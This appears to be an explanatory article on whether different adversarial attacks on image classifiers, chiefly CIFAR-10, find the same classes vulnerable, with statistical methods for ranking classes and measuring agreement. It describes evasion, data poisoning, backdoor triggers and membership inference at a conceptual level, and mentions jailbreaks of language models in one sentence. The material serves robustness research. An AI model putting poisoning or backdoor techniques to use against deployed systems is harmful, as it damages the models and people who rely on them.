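# Do Different Adversarial Attacks Find the Same Classes Vulnerable for the Same Reason?

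## Class vulnerability and the question of a common cause

An image classifier assigns each picture one label, called a class, from a fixed list. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs widely used in this field, has ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The classifier is usually a neural network that computes a score for every class and outputs the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the network's parameters until its labels match the known labels of many example pictures.

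An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make a model fail or give away information. Attacks succeed more often on some classes than on others. Under one attack, a classifier may still label most cars correctly but mislabel most cats, and the order of vulnerability is often similar under a different attack. Both attacks may exploit some underlying weakness of the cat class, and several papers conclude something like this, but the similar order has other possible explanations, some of them mundane.

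### Four kinds of attack

*SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026) surveys how attackers can work together and defines the main attacks on machine learning, four of which matter for comparing classes.

Evasion attacks happen after training. For example, an attacker slightly changes the pixels in a photo of a cat so that the classifier outputs "dog" while a person still sees the same cat. A perturbation budget limits the change, commonly to 8/255 of each pixel value's range on CIFAR-10. Within that limit, the attacker looks for the change that most increases the loss, a number measuring how wrong the output is. The attack succeeds on an image if the model mislabels it. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack, and robust error is the remaining share.

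Poisoning happens before or during training. An attacker might add doctored pictures to the training set so that the finished model labels a particular airplane photo "frog". A targeted attack like this succeeds if the model gives the target the chosen label, while general sabotage succeeds if accuracy drops on ordinary test images.

A backdoor is a kind of poisoning that takes effect only when a picture contains a trigger. Suppose the attacker pastes a small yellow square onto some training pictures and labels them all "truck". The trained model then behaves normally on pictures without the square but classifies pictures with the square as trucks. The attack's success rate is the share of pictures with the trigger that get the attacker's label.

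Membership inference tries to determine whether a model was trained on a particular example, without altering anything. An attacker who has a patient's scan, for example, might query a hospital's model and look for the extra confidence that models often show on their training examples. The attack succeeds if it distinguishes members of the training set from non-members better than guessing would.

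Success means something different for each of these attacks. Membership inference can expose a class even when the model labels every picture in it correctly. Targeted poisoning involves two classes, the one the target belongs to and the one the attacker wants, so "the vulnerable class" is ambiguous. For language models, Duddu and colleagues count jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards) as evasion, and the items to rank are then harmful requests rather than classes.

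### What an average hides

When every class has the same number of test images, overall robust accuracy is the mean of the per-class robust accuracies. A mean of 50% could come from ten classes at 50% each, or from five at 90% and five at 10%.

Real models look more like the uneven case. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, attacked a defended CIFAR-10 model with projected gradient descent (PGD), an evasion attack that takes many small steps. Robust accuracy was 67% on automobiles and 17% on cats, with an average of roughly 44%. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists a model with an average robust accuracy of 31.30% and a worst-class accuracy of exactly zero on Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset with many more classes. With so many classes, the lowest score is expected to be partly bad luck, but the failure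 still matters to anyone who depends on that class, which an attacker can choose to target.

Vulnerability to targeted data poisoning also varies within a class, so a class's success rate is an average over images that can differ a lot. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) describes 900 attacks on 100 airplane images from CIFAR-10, with eight trials of each. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks succeeded every time and 17.44% succeeded less than 40% of the time.

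### From the early studies to 2026

Researchers found the gaps between classes while studying adversarial training, the main defence against evasion. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst version of each picture within the budget, rather than on the original picture as ordinary training does. It seeks the model f with the lowest average of max L(f(x + δ), y), where L is the loss, x the picture, y its label and δ any change no larger than the budget ε. In practice, this means repeatedly attacking the current model and training it on the resulting pictures.

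Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, found that cats were far more vulnerable than the other classes in CIFAR-10. A shortage of training examples can't explain this, because every CIFAR-10 class has the same number. The gap was already present in normally trained models, whose worst class was about 9 points below the mean accuracy on clean (unattacked) images. After adversarial training, it was about 30 points below.

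Benz and colleagues also changed the network architecture and training settings, but the profile of strong and weak classes stayed nearly the same. On CIFAR-10, the profiles of different architectures had cosine similarities above 0.93, where 1 means the same shape. Most of these comparisons used accuracy on clean images, so they are weaker evidence about attacks. When the team replaced the attack with natural corruptions such as frost, the worst class was usually dog instead of cat.

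Xu and colleagues disagreed about normal training, reporting that it produced negligible differences between classes. Their own table shows clean error of 11.3% for cats and 1.8% for cars, a gap of only 9.5 points, but the rate for cats is about six times the rate for cars. Adversarial training raised these errors to 34.8% and 6.1%. Under attack, the normally trained model failed on 100% of images in every class, so those results can't be used to rank the classes by vulnerability.

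Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, found gaps in robustness between classes on six datasets, from 6 points on handwritten digits to 80 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the most and least robust classes were the same under every attack and defence they tried. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021) examined 19 CIFAR-10 models and found that, under attack, they misclassified most birds, cats, deer and dogs but still classified most vehicles and horses correctly.

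The basic pattern has held up. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) scored 17 robust CIFAR-10 models without running any attack. The score is a guaranteed lower bound on the change needed to flip a label, averaged over each class. Cat was weakest in 13 models and dog in the other four. In those four, the two scores differ by at most about 0.015, well within the paper's conservative sampling-error bound of 0.069, so sampling error may explain the exceptions.

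The claim that more robustness brings more inequality has held up less well. Shah and colleagues find that the raw gap between the best and worst class grows as models become more robust. But the Gini coefficient in their table, which measures inequality relative to the average, mostly falls. The five CIFAR-10 models with the highest overall scores have the five lowest Gini values.

Adversarial training also widens the gap between classes on ImageNet, though less. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, fine-tuned a standard network adversarially for ten epochs (passes through the training data). The standard deviation of clean error across classes rose only from 15.65 to 17.78 points. Under attack it rose from 4.71 to 15.77, but mainly because the undefended model's mean error was 94%, which left little room for classes to differ.

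The size of the gap also depends on more than the data. Jin and colleagues started from a CIFAR-10 model with 52.51% average robust accuracy and 23.20% on its worst class. Two epochs of fine-tuning with a penalty on concentrated confusions between classes raised worst-class robust accuracy to 36.30% and slightly increased the average. They also found that the weakest class can differ between the training and test images.

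Why some classes are more vulnerable than others is still an open question. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) notes that the robust accuracies of classes tend to form two clusters, and leaves explaining this to future work.

### Same ranking, same reason?

Many of these papers go from finding a stable ranking to claiming what causes it. Before running their experiments, Benz and colleagues wrote into their protocol that if a class is weak on both model A and model B, architecture has little to do with it. That inference is reasonable, and it leaves the dataset as the suspected cause. Tian and colleagues and Shah and colleagues reach the same conclusion. But a dataset has many properties, including photo backgrounds, lookalike classes and variety within a class, and two attacks could each depend on a different one.

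Let v_A(k) and v_B(k) be the vulnerability of class k to attacks A and B. The same classes are vulnerable to both attacks if sorting the classes by v_A and by v_B gives similar orders, which can be checked by measurement. They are vulnerable for the same reason if some property of the data or the model drives both vulnerabilities, so that changing this property for a class would change both v_A(k) and v_B(k). Similar orders alone do not show what would happen after such a change.

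At least five things could make the lists match.

Chance is the simplest explanation. Two random, unrelated rankings of ten classes would share both the top and the bottom class in one of 90 comparisons on average. Such a match is more likely to turn up when someone compares many pairs of attacks and reports the closest one. Repeating the result on 17 models is weaker evidence against chance than it seems when the models were trained on largely the same images.

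Attacks can also agree because they are scored the same way, which is easier to overlook. Xu and colleagues define robust error as clean error plus the images that the model classifies correctly until they are attacked. The same clean errors therefore count towards every evasion attack's score on a given model, so two attacks would agree somewhat even if they had nothing else in common. In their adversarially trained model, robust error was 82.7% for cats and 34.3% for cars, and clean errors accounted for 28.7 points of the 48.4-point gap. The rest came from the attack, which succeeded on about 73% of the cats and 30% of the cars that the model had first classified correctly.

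Another possible common cause is class difficulty, meaning how hard a class is to classify without an attack. Xu and colleagues give a mathematical example with two classes of points, each a round Gaussian cloud, whose centres lie at equal distances on either side of the origin. The classes differ only in that one cloud is K times as spread out as the other (K > 1). Even without an attack, the best straight boundary makes more errors on the spread-out class. Training against an attacker who can shift every point by up to ε towards the other side has the same effect as moving both centres ε closer to the origin in every coordinate. The boundary that minimises total error then moves towards the spread-out class, which raises that class's clean error and lowers the compact class's. In this example, ordinary difficulty is enough to create a weak class, and adversarial training makes it weaker.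 If real rankings arise this way, the attacks do have a common cause, but it is ordinary difficulty rather than a specifically adversarial weakness, and a table of clean accuracy would have revealed most of it.

A class could also be the most vulnerable to two different attacks for unrelated reasons. Cat images might be vulnerable to evasion because cats look like dogs, and to membership inference because cat photos vary so much. Even evasion alone may have more than one cause. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) attributes adversarial examples partly to "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse, and partly to "adversarial bugs" that do not rely on such patterns.

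The last possibility is that the attacks share one cause. Duddu and colleagues collect results from separate studies in which long-tailed training sets, which contain many rare kinds of example, are associated with more successful evasion and membership inference. The long tail is therefore a real candidate, but separate correlations do not show that both attacks hit the same classes, and in CIFAR-10 all classes are equally common. Another candidate is inside the model. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial vulnerability to the way networks pack many features into too few dimensions, which makes the features interfere. The supporting experiment compares networks rather than classes, so it does not yet explain why cats should be more vulnerable than trucks.

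Agreement between two attacks is stronger evidence of a common cause when it would be unlikely without one. The fast gradient sign method, a standard evasion attack, takes one step in the direction that increases the loss, and PGD takes many such steps. Both typically use the same loss, model, images and budget. They would rank classes similarly under almost any explanation, so their agreement is very weak evidence for a common cause. Evasion and membership inference share far less. Evasion changes pixels to get a wrong label, while membership inference leaves the image unchanged and looks for signs that the model was trained on it. If both find the same classes most vulnerable, a quirk of method is a much less plausible explanation.

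Weak attacks can agree because they make the same mistakes, as happened in one privacy study. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2021) compares several attacks on the same training records. The records that two of the weaker attacks both identified had the lowest vulnerability under a leave-one-out attack, which is built around the effect of removing a single record from training.

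Comparing dissimilar attacks does not rule out every other explanation for a shared weakness, however, because the attacks can still share a model, a dataset and class difficulty. *SoK* (2025), a survey of privacy-enhancing technologies, links membership inference to overfitting and to how uniform each class is, and notes that models tend to memorise rare classes. A rare, varied class is also likely to be hard to classify, so it could be weak under both evasion and membership inference without any special adversarial flaw behind either result.

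## Ranking classes under a single attack

Comparing two attacks requires ranking the classes from most to least vulnerable under each one. To produce a ranking, researchers attack the test images, count the failures in each class and sort the classes by the result. They count failures in different ways, and the method can change the order.

### Pushed out of a class or into it

When an attack makes a classifier label a photo of a deer "cat", deer is the source class, meaning the true label, and cat is the class the image ends up in. Robust accuracy ranks classes as sources, so a class counts as vulnerable if the model mislabels many of its images under attack. But an attacker who wants a road sign labeled "stop", whatever it really is, needs to know how easy it is to push images into that class.

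Medi, Grabinski and Keuper (2024), in *Towards Class-wise Robustness Analysis*, measured this with the Class False Positive Score (CFPS), the share of a model's errors that end up in a given class c:

CFPS(c) = (number of images from other classes that the model labels c) / (number of images that the model mislabels)

The class scores add up to 1, so an even spread over ten classes would give each class 0.10. If a model mislabelled 5,000 images and labelled 900 of them "cat", cat would score 0.18. It would also score 0.18 if the model mislabelled 50 images and labelled 9 of them "cat", because the score does not depend on how often the model fails overall.

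Medi and colleagues applied the score to adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models with several architectures. On clean images, bird, deer and dog had the lowest accuracy, but other images were rarely misclassified as them. Airplane and cat were the most common wrong labels. Under PGD with a budget of 8/255, deer had the lowest robust accuracy, and cat was the most common wrong label. The team then ran a targeted version of PGD, which tries to produce one chosen wrong label, on a single model with a budget of 2/255. This attack succeeded more often when the target was "cat" than when it was "deer", even though deer had the lowest robust accuracy under the 8/255 attack.

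They suggest, without testing it, that cat photos vary so much that the region a model labels "cat" borders those of almost all other classes. Part of the pattern may come from a model's bias towards the label "cat", which makes it get more cats right but mislabel more deer as cats. This improves cat's robust accuracy and worsens its CFPS. Deer's last place may also be particular to these models, since Tian and colleagues found cat weakest in every defended CIFAR-10 model they attacked.

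Class accuracy can be defined in more than one way. Medi and colleagues' printed formula gives a class credit for every image of another class that the model doesn't assign to it. With ten classes of equal size, a model that never used the label "deer" would score 90% on deer. The deer result above doesn't depend on this formula, because it is based on the number of deer images that the models labelled correctly.

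Some defences treat the two directions as separate problems. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) describes Balance Adversarial Training, which aims at both "source-class fairness" and "target-class fairness".

### Fixed budget or smallest change

Robust accuracy uses the same perturbation budget for every image. The alternative is to find the size of the smallest perturbation that succeeds on each image x, written ε*(x). *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples* (Raina and Gales, 2023) ranks individual images this way, and we can use the same values to rank classes.

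Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of images with ε*(x) greater than ε, so a fixed-budget score is one point on the curve of robust accuracy against ε. The curves for two classes can cross. For example, a class with a few very fragile images and many sturdy ones can have lower robust accuracy than another class at a small budget and higher robust accuracy at a large one.

In *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions*, Bosman, Münz and colleagues found such a crossing between two networks trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. At a budget of 0.012 (about 3/255), the networks had robust accuracies of 94.8% and 93.9%. At 0.04 (about 10/255), the first network's accuracy fell to 40.4% and the second's to 71.9%. Testing only at the smaller budget would have made the networks look almost equally robust.

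For each digit, the team collected the smallest changes for up to 100 test images into what they call a robustness distribution. Many digits had clearly different distributions, but on one network a standard statistical test found no significant difference for nine of the ten pairs among the digits 2 to 6. The ranking of digits also depended on the network, since one network could be more robust than another on one digit and less robust on a different digit.

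Ranking classes also requires choosing a single number to summarize each class's distribution. The median gives the budget at which half the class has failed, while the tenth percentile describes the most fragile images, and the two can rank classes differently.

Smallest changes are also hard to measure. A successful attack gives only an upper bound on ε*, because it may have missed a smaller change that also works. Bosman and colleagues instead used a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no change within a given radius can succeed. Even with up to an hour per query on small digit networks, about 2% of the images produced time-outs or memory failures. For larger models, an attack is usually the only practical option, and a class can then look robust because the attack searches poorly on its images. Testing several fixed budgets takes less computation and can show whether the curves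 cross.

### Images the model already gets wrong

If a model already labels a cat photo "dog" before an attack, a measure of vulnerability can either include or exclude that photo. In one test by Tian and colleagues, a defended model labelled 710 of 1,000 cat images correctly before the attack and 262 after it. Robust accuracy, which counts all the images, was 26.2%. The attack's success rate, which counts only the initially correct ones, was 63% (448 of 710), assuming that the attack never turned a wrong label into a right one.

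The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two classes. Suppose a model correctly labels 600 of 1,000 images in class A before an attack and 400 after it, while in class B it correctly labels 900 of 1,000 before and 450 after. Class A has the lower robust accuracy, 40% against 45%, but class B has the higher attack success rate, because the attack changed the label on half of the images the model had labeled correctly, against a third in class A. Attack success rate is better for comparing attacks because it excludes the errors the model makes without an attack, which are the same whichever attack is used.

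That measure is also biased, because it drops misclassified images, which are the hardest members of a class. Bosman and colleagues leave these images out of their distributions, though they note that robust accuracy should include them, with the smallest change needed for misclassification counted as effectively zero. On one of their networks, this left 83 of 100 eights but all 100 zeros, which makes the eights look more robust than they are. Raina and Gales instead define success as any change of label. Taken literally, this definition counts an attack as successful even if it corrects the model's label for a cat from "dog" to "cat".

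### Attacks aimed at a chosen class

With ten classes, a targeted attack has 90 source-target pairs, each with its own success rate. Averaging over targets gives a score for each source class, and averaging over sources gives a score for each target class.

Averaging over targets can hide a single target class that the attack reaches easily. Suppose an attack turns 80% of class A into one lookalike class and 5% into each of the other eight, while it turns 15% of class B into each of its nine targets. The averages are 13% for A and 15% for B, so B looks slightly more vulnerable. But an attacker who can choose the target can cause at least 80% of class A to be misclassified. For class B, the figure could be as low as 15%, if the same images fail for every target.

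In practice, an attack turns a class into some classes much more readily than others. Of the 738 cats that the model of Tian and colleagues mislabelled under attack, 254 came out as dogs and only 14 as ships. That attack was untargeted, but Bosman and colleagues saw similar unevenness when they chose the targets. They measured the smallest change needed to turn a handwritten nine into each of the other digits, and the distributions of these changes differed significantly for most of the targets.

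Another way to combine targets is to try every wrong class on each image and keep the best result. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) did this with 100 PGD steps per target and lowered the measured robust accuracy of one defence from 55% to 37%. The attack also used an objective designed for that defence, so the choice of targets may not explain the whole drop.

### How far apart two classes must be

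The model classifies each attacked image either correctly or incorrectly, so a robust accuracy p measured on n images has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). This is the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the accuracy on unlimited similar images. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so at a robust accuracy of 39%, the standard error is √(0.39 × 0.61/1,000) = 0.0154, or about 1.5 percentage points.

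The difference between two such classes has a standard error of 2.2 points, about 1.4 times the standard error for one class. A 2-point gap is smaller than that, so a new set of photos could easily reverse it. The gap would have to be about 4.3 points to be significant at the usual 95% level. Establishing a 2-point gap at that level would take roughly 4,600 images per class.

The table gives scores from Tian and colleagues for one CIFAR-10 model with standard adversarial training. PGD had full access to the model. The transfer-based attack computed its changes on a different, undefended model and is much weaker.

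| Class | Robust accuracy under PGD (%) | Robust accuracy under the transfer-based attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 25.3 | 68.3 |
| Deer | 36.7 | 78.9 |
| Dog | 38.6 | 69.2 |
| Bird | 39.1 | 71.0 |
| Frog | 57.4 | 86.3 |
| Horse | 59.5 | 82.9 |
| Ship | 63.1 | 87.6 |
| Airplane | 63.8 | 84.5 |
| Truck | 66.8 | 86.4 |
| Automobile | 71.6 | 87.7 |

Under PGD, cat is clearly the most vulnerable class. Deer, dog and bird are effectively tied, and all three are clearly more vulnerable than frog. The data don't support the ten distinct ranks that sorting the column gives. Comparing all 45 pairs of classes also requires a stricter threshold than 95%, because a few pairs would otherwise appear different by chance.

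Slow attacks make class rankings less certain because researchers run them on fewer images. Tian and colleagues ran the Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses a different loss from PGD, on 200 images per class. Cat was again the weakest class in all four of their defended models, but only by 0.5 to 3.3 points, which is less than the standard error of about 4.9 points for such a difference. The agreement across models is some evidence that cat is the weakest class, but if all four were tested on the same 200 cat images, it is weaker evidence than four independent tests would give.

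### Attacks that are too weak or too strong

A very weak attack causes almost no new errors, so every class scores close to 100% if only initially correct images count. If all images count, each class stays near its clean accuracy, and the ranking mostly reflects clean errors. A very strong attack pushes every class's accuracy towards zero. Near either extreme, the differences caused by the attack shrink faster than the random error, so the order becomes increasingly random.

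Suppose an attack succeeds twice as often on class A as on class B, with 1,000 images in each. At success rates of 20% and 10%, the gap is more than six times its standard error. At 0.2% and 0.1%, the attack is expected to succeed on only two images from A and one from B, and the gap is about 0.6 times its standard error. Class A is still twice as vulnerable, but 1,000 images per class are too few to detect the difference reliably.

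The table shows this compression among the most robust classes. Frog, truck, ship and automobile are within 1.4 points of one another under the transfer-based attack, too close to rank, but they span 14 points under PGD.

*Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class* (Pethick, Chrysos and Cevher, 2023) reports a worst-class robust accuracy of zero on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and only 100 test images for each. The weakest 20 classes averaged 6.5%. When the model misclassifies every attacked image in a class, the formula gives a standard error of zero. This is misleading, because a class with a true robust accuracy of 3% would still have about a 5% chance of scoring zero on 100 images.

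Differences between classes can reappear when the attack budget changes. Xu and colleagues found no class differences to rank in their normally trained model, but classes did differ when Pethick and colleagues attacked another normally trained CIFAR-10 model at several budgets.

A stronger attack can also separate classes that look tied. In the same study, the two weakest classes of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model scored 23.5% and 24.5% under PGD, going by their reported average. Under AutoAttack, which combines several attacks and is stronger than PGD, the lowest two scores were 12.6% and 16.7%, a gap of more than twice its standard error.

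A weak attack is more worrying when it gives a clear but wrong order. Tian and colleagues attacked a defended model whose confidence was spread unusually evenly over the classes, which gave PGD little guidance on where to move. Robust accuracy under PGD was 41.0% for bird and 47.9% for deer, a gap of about three standard errors. They then used Temperature-PGD, a variant that sharpens the confidences before computing the loss. Bird fell to 33.3% and deer to 23.0%, reversing the order by an even clearer margin. Testing more images with PGD would only have made the wrong order look more certain. Because an attack can miss changes that would work, measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value, and a ranking can be wrong if the attack searches even one class poorly.

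### Why one training run is not enough

Testing one model is enough for a claim about that model, but a claim about cats in CIFAR-10 requires testing several, because training is partly random. A number called the seed determines the initial parameters and the order of the training images, so training with a different seed produces a different model even if nothing else changes.

Pethick and colleagues adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 model with three seeds. Average robust accuracy was 51.6% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, while robust accuracy for the worst class was 20.7% with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, but a spread of 2.5 points is large enough to reorder the classes in the middle of the table.

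Average accuracy varies less between runs than accuracy on individual classes, because changes in individual classes partly cancel. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) reports an average robust accuracy of 22.3% over five runs on an unbalanced version of CIFAR-100, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points. The paper reasonably presents this as evidence of consistent performance, but the average would vary this little even if the 100 class scores each varied independently with a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

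Much larger swings between seeds are possible. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small MNIST networks that differed only in their seeds and all had a clean accuracy of about 99.5%. At a budget of 0.007, a verifier could prove an average of 54.3% of 100 test images safe, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points across seeds. These were real differences between models, because sampling error on 100 images is only about 5 points and the networks that did well on one half of the images also did well on the other half (correlation 0.986).

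On a second dataset, photos of frost on Mars, this correlation fell as low as 0.31. Le and Cao interpret this as a failure to generalise to new images. But at that budget the standard deviation across seeds was 5.9 points, not much more than 100 images could produce by chance, so there may have been little real difference between seeds to carry over to new images. Both results concern whole models, and an image without a proof of safety is not necessarily vulnerable. The results are a reason to measure the spread for each class, but they don't provide an estimate of it.

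To compare two classes over several runs, one can subtract their scores within each run and average the differences. If the difference has a standard deviation of 3.5 points across runs, the standard error of the average is 2.0 points with three runs and 1.1 with ten. But more runs don't remove the sampling error from the test images, because every model is tested on the same images.

When training stops also matters. Benz and colleagues found that class accuracies fluctuate strongly early in training. Pethick and colleagues compared two rules for choosing which saved version of a model to keep. Choosing by average robust accuracy gave a worst-class score of 23.5%, and choosing by the worst class gave 28.6%.

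### What to report with a ranking

Another team could reproduce a ranking if it came with the following details:

- the dataset, the exact test images and the number per class
- the architecture, training method, seeds and rule for choosing the saved version of each model
- the attack's loss, number of steps, step size, restarts and budget, with results from a stronger attack as a check
- whether the score ranks source or target classes, and how it combines targets
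- whether it uses a fixed budget or the smallest change, and in the second case which summary, such as the median
- how it treats images that the model mislabels before the attack
- the standard error of the differences between classes, over both images and training runs, with inseparable classes listed as ties

It also helps to publish the true label and the predicted labels before and after the attack for each image in each run. Readers can then recompute robust accuracy, the success rate on initially correct images and the CFPS, and check whether the class ranking changes with the metric.

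## Measuring agreement between rankings

Two attacks rarely rank ten classes in exactly the same order. A rank correlation measures how closely their rankings match, from -1 for exactly opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Values near 0 mean that knowing one ranking is little help in predicting the other.

Papers on class vulnerability often look only at the weakest and strongest classes and don't calculate correlations between the full rankings. Tian and colleagues claimed consistency because cat was always weakest and automobile always strongest. Shah and colleagues similarly counted how often cat was weakest and how often automobile was strongest (10 of 17 models). Both comparisons ignore the other eight classes. However, Tian and colleagues also published every class's score under five evasion attacks, which is enough to calculate the correlations.

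### Five attacks on one model

The scores below are for the same adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model as in the earlier table, with three attacks added. The five include PGD with 20 steps, the one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and the transfer-based attack, which runs PGD on the undefended model. The other two work as follows:

- The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) uses a loss based on the gap between the score of the true class and the highest score of any other class.
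- The query-based attack has no access to the model's parameters, so it tries batches of random changes and uses the model's outputs to steer later batches.

Each cell gives robust accuracy in percent, with the rank in brackets. Rank 1 is the most vulnerable class.

| Class | FGSM | PGD | CW | Transfer-based | Query-based | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 41.5 (1) | 25.3 (1) | 37.7 (1) | 68.3 (1) | 31.4 (1) | 5 |
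| Dog | 49.4 (2) | 38.6 (3) | 41.0 (2) | 69.2 (2) | 49.0 (4) | 13 |
| Deer | 54.2 (4) | 36.7 (2) | 41.5 (3) | 78.9 (4) | 42.7 (2) | 15 |
| Bird | 51.9 (3) | 39.1 (4) | 43.0 (4) | 71.0 (3) | 43.7 (3) | 17 |
| Horse | 72.5 (5) | 59.5 (6) | 60.0 (6) | 82.9 (5) | 60.1 (6) | 28 |
| Frog | 73.9 (7) | 57.4 (5) | 57.5 (5) | 86.3 (7) | 53.7 (5) | 29 |
| Airplane | 73.7 (6) | 63.8 (8) | 67.5 (7) | 84.5 (6) | 67.5 (8) | 35 |
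| Ship | 78.5 (8.5) | 63.1 (7) | 71.5 (8) | 87.6 (9) | 64.4 (7) | 39.5 |
| Truck | 78.5 (8.5) | 66.8 (9) | 72.0 (9) | 86.4 (8) | 71.1 (9) | 43.5 |
| Automobile | 81.2 (10) | 71.6 (10) | 79.5 (10) | 87.7 (10) | 77.7 (10) | 50 |

Ship and truck have the same score under FGSM, so they share the average of ranks 8 and 9.

### Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau

Spearman's rho is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation coefficient calculated on ranks instead of scores. When there are no ties, it simplifies to

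ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of classes and d is the difference between a class's two ranks. With ten classes, the denominator is 990.

The PGD and CW rankings differ only in the order of deer and dog and the order of ship and airplane. Each of these four classes moves by one place, so Σd² = 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/990 = 0.98. The rankings from PGD and the query-based attack differ only in the order of dog and bird, which gives ρ = 0.99. Between PGD and the transfer-based attack, eight classes move by one or two places, so Σd² = 20 and ρ = 0.88.

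Kendall's tau compares the classes two at a time. If the two attacks put C pairs in the same order and D pairs in opposite orders, then

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Ten classes make 45 pairs. PGD and the transfer-based attack rank 39 of them in the same order and the other six in opposite order: deer and dog, deer and bird, frog and horse, frog and airplane, ship and airplane, and ship and truck. So τ = (39 − 6)/45 = 0.73. The same two rankings have a ρ of 0.88, so a τ from one paper isn't comparable with a ρ from another.

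Rho squares the differences in rank, so a class that moves a long way lowers it a lot, whereas tau only counts reversed pairs. Suppose one attack moves the weakest of ten classes to the top and leaves the rest in order. That reverses nine pairs, so tau is 0.60, while rho falls to 0.45. If an attack instead reverses the order within each of three groups of three neighbouring classes, it also reverses nine pairs and tau is still 0.60, but no class moves more than two places and rho is 0.85. Tau is simpler to interpret, but rho is the better choice if a single badly misplaced class matters most.

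Neither measure accounts for how far apart the scores are. Under PGD, cat is 11.4 points below the next class and ship is 0.7 points below airplane, but each gap counts as one rank. PGD and the transfer-based attack order six pairs of classes differently, but none of these reversals is well established, because in every pair at least one of the attacks shows a gap of less than two standard errors. For example, the transfer-based attack puts dog 9.7 points below deer, while PGD puts deer 1.9 points below dog.

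Unlike a rank correlation, the Pearson correlation of the raw scores uses the size of the gaps between classes. For PGD and the transfer-based attack it is 0.92, and it rises to 0.96 without deer, so that one class accounts for about half of the shortfall from 1. However, a single extreme class can also create a high correlation. Charles Spearman, after whom rho is named, discussed the advantages of ranks in 1904, and Revelle (2014), in *Charles Spearman*, gives their robustness to outliers as the main one.

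### Agreement among all five attacks

Kendall's W summarises the agreement among any number of rankings. The calculation starts by adding up each class's ranks, as in the last column of the table. If the attacks all agreed, the sums would run from 5 to 50 in steps of 5. If the rankings had nothing in common, the sums would all tend towards the middle. W compares the actual spread with the largest possible one:

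W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of attacks and S is the sum of the squared distances between the rank sums and their mean. In the table, the mean is 27.5 and S is 1,948, so W = 12 × 1,948 / (25 × 990) = 0.944. Correcting for the tie under FGSM raises W to 0.946.

W runs from 0 to 1, but unrelated rankings give a W above 0. Legendre (2005), in *Species Associations*, uses the identity W = ((m − 1)r + 1)/m, where m is the number of rankings and r is the average rho over all pairs. When the average rho is 0, W is therefore 0.5 for two rankings and 0.2 for five. For the five attacks here, the average rho is 0.93, which is easier to interpret than W because 0 means no agreement.

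The individual values of rho reveal a pattern that W hides:

| | PGD | CW | Transfer-based | Query-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.89 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| PGD | | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| CW | | | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Transfer-based | | | | 0.87 |

FGSM and the transfer-based attack give almost exactly the same order (0.997 before rounding), and so do PGD and the query-based attack. Agreement between these two groups is lower. The attacks' strength is a more likely explanation for this grouping than how they work. FGSM and the transfer-based attack are the weakest of the five, leaving average robust accuracies of 65.5% and 80.2%, compared with 52% to 57% for the others, and rankings under weak attacks depend more on clean errors. Grouping the attacks by how they work would put the transfer-based attack with PGD, since it is a form of PGD, and would separate the query-based attack from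 PGD, since it never uses the model's gradients.

W can also be high when one attack's ranking differs from all the others. Suppose four attacks rank the classes identically and a fifth attack's ranking is uncorrelated with theirs. The average rho is then 0.6 and W is 0.68, which is highly significant with ten classes. If the four attacks are versions of PGD with different numbers of steps, W mostly measures how consistent PGD's rankings are across step counts.

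In an example with real ecological data, Legendre ranks ten sampling sites by the abundance of each of four mite species, which gives four rankings. W is 0.44, which is significant at the 5% level (p = 0.045), but one of the species has correlations of −0.42, 0.01 and −0.09 with the other three. The test's null hypothesis is that all the rankings are independent, so rejecting it shows only that some of them agree. To find out which, Legendre shuffles one ranking at a time and checks whether W drops.

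Rankings can all agree for a mundane reason. Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, ranked six attacks, rather than classes, by a geometric property of the changes they cause inside a network. The order was similar across six network architectures, with a W of 0.92. Armenta attributes the order to how far each attack pushes images past the boundary between two classes, and reports that the plain change in the network's output scores was at least as consistent. The geometric property was therefore not needed to explain the agreement.

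### What ten classes can establish

A permutation test checks whether a correlation could easily have arisen by chance. It keeps one ranking fixed, shuffles the other many times and counts how often the shuffled rankings agree with the fixed one at least as well as the real one does. With ten classes, a computer can go through all 3,628,800 possible orders. About 2,900 of them match the PGD ranking at least as closely as the transfer-based ranking does. Doubling the count, to include equally strong disagreement, gives a p-value of 0.0016.

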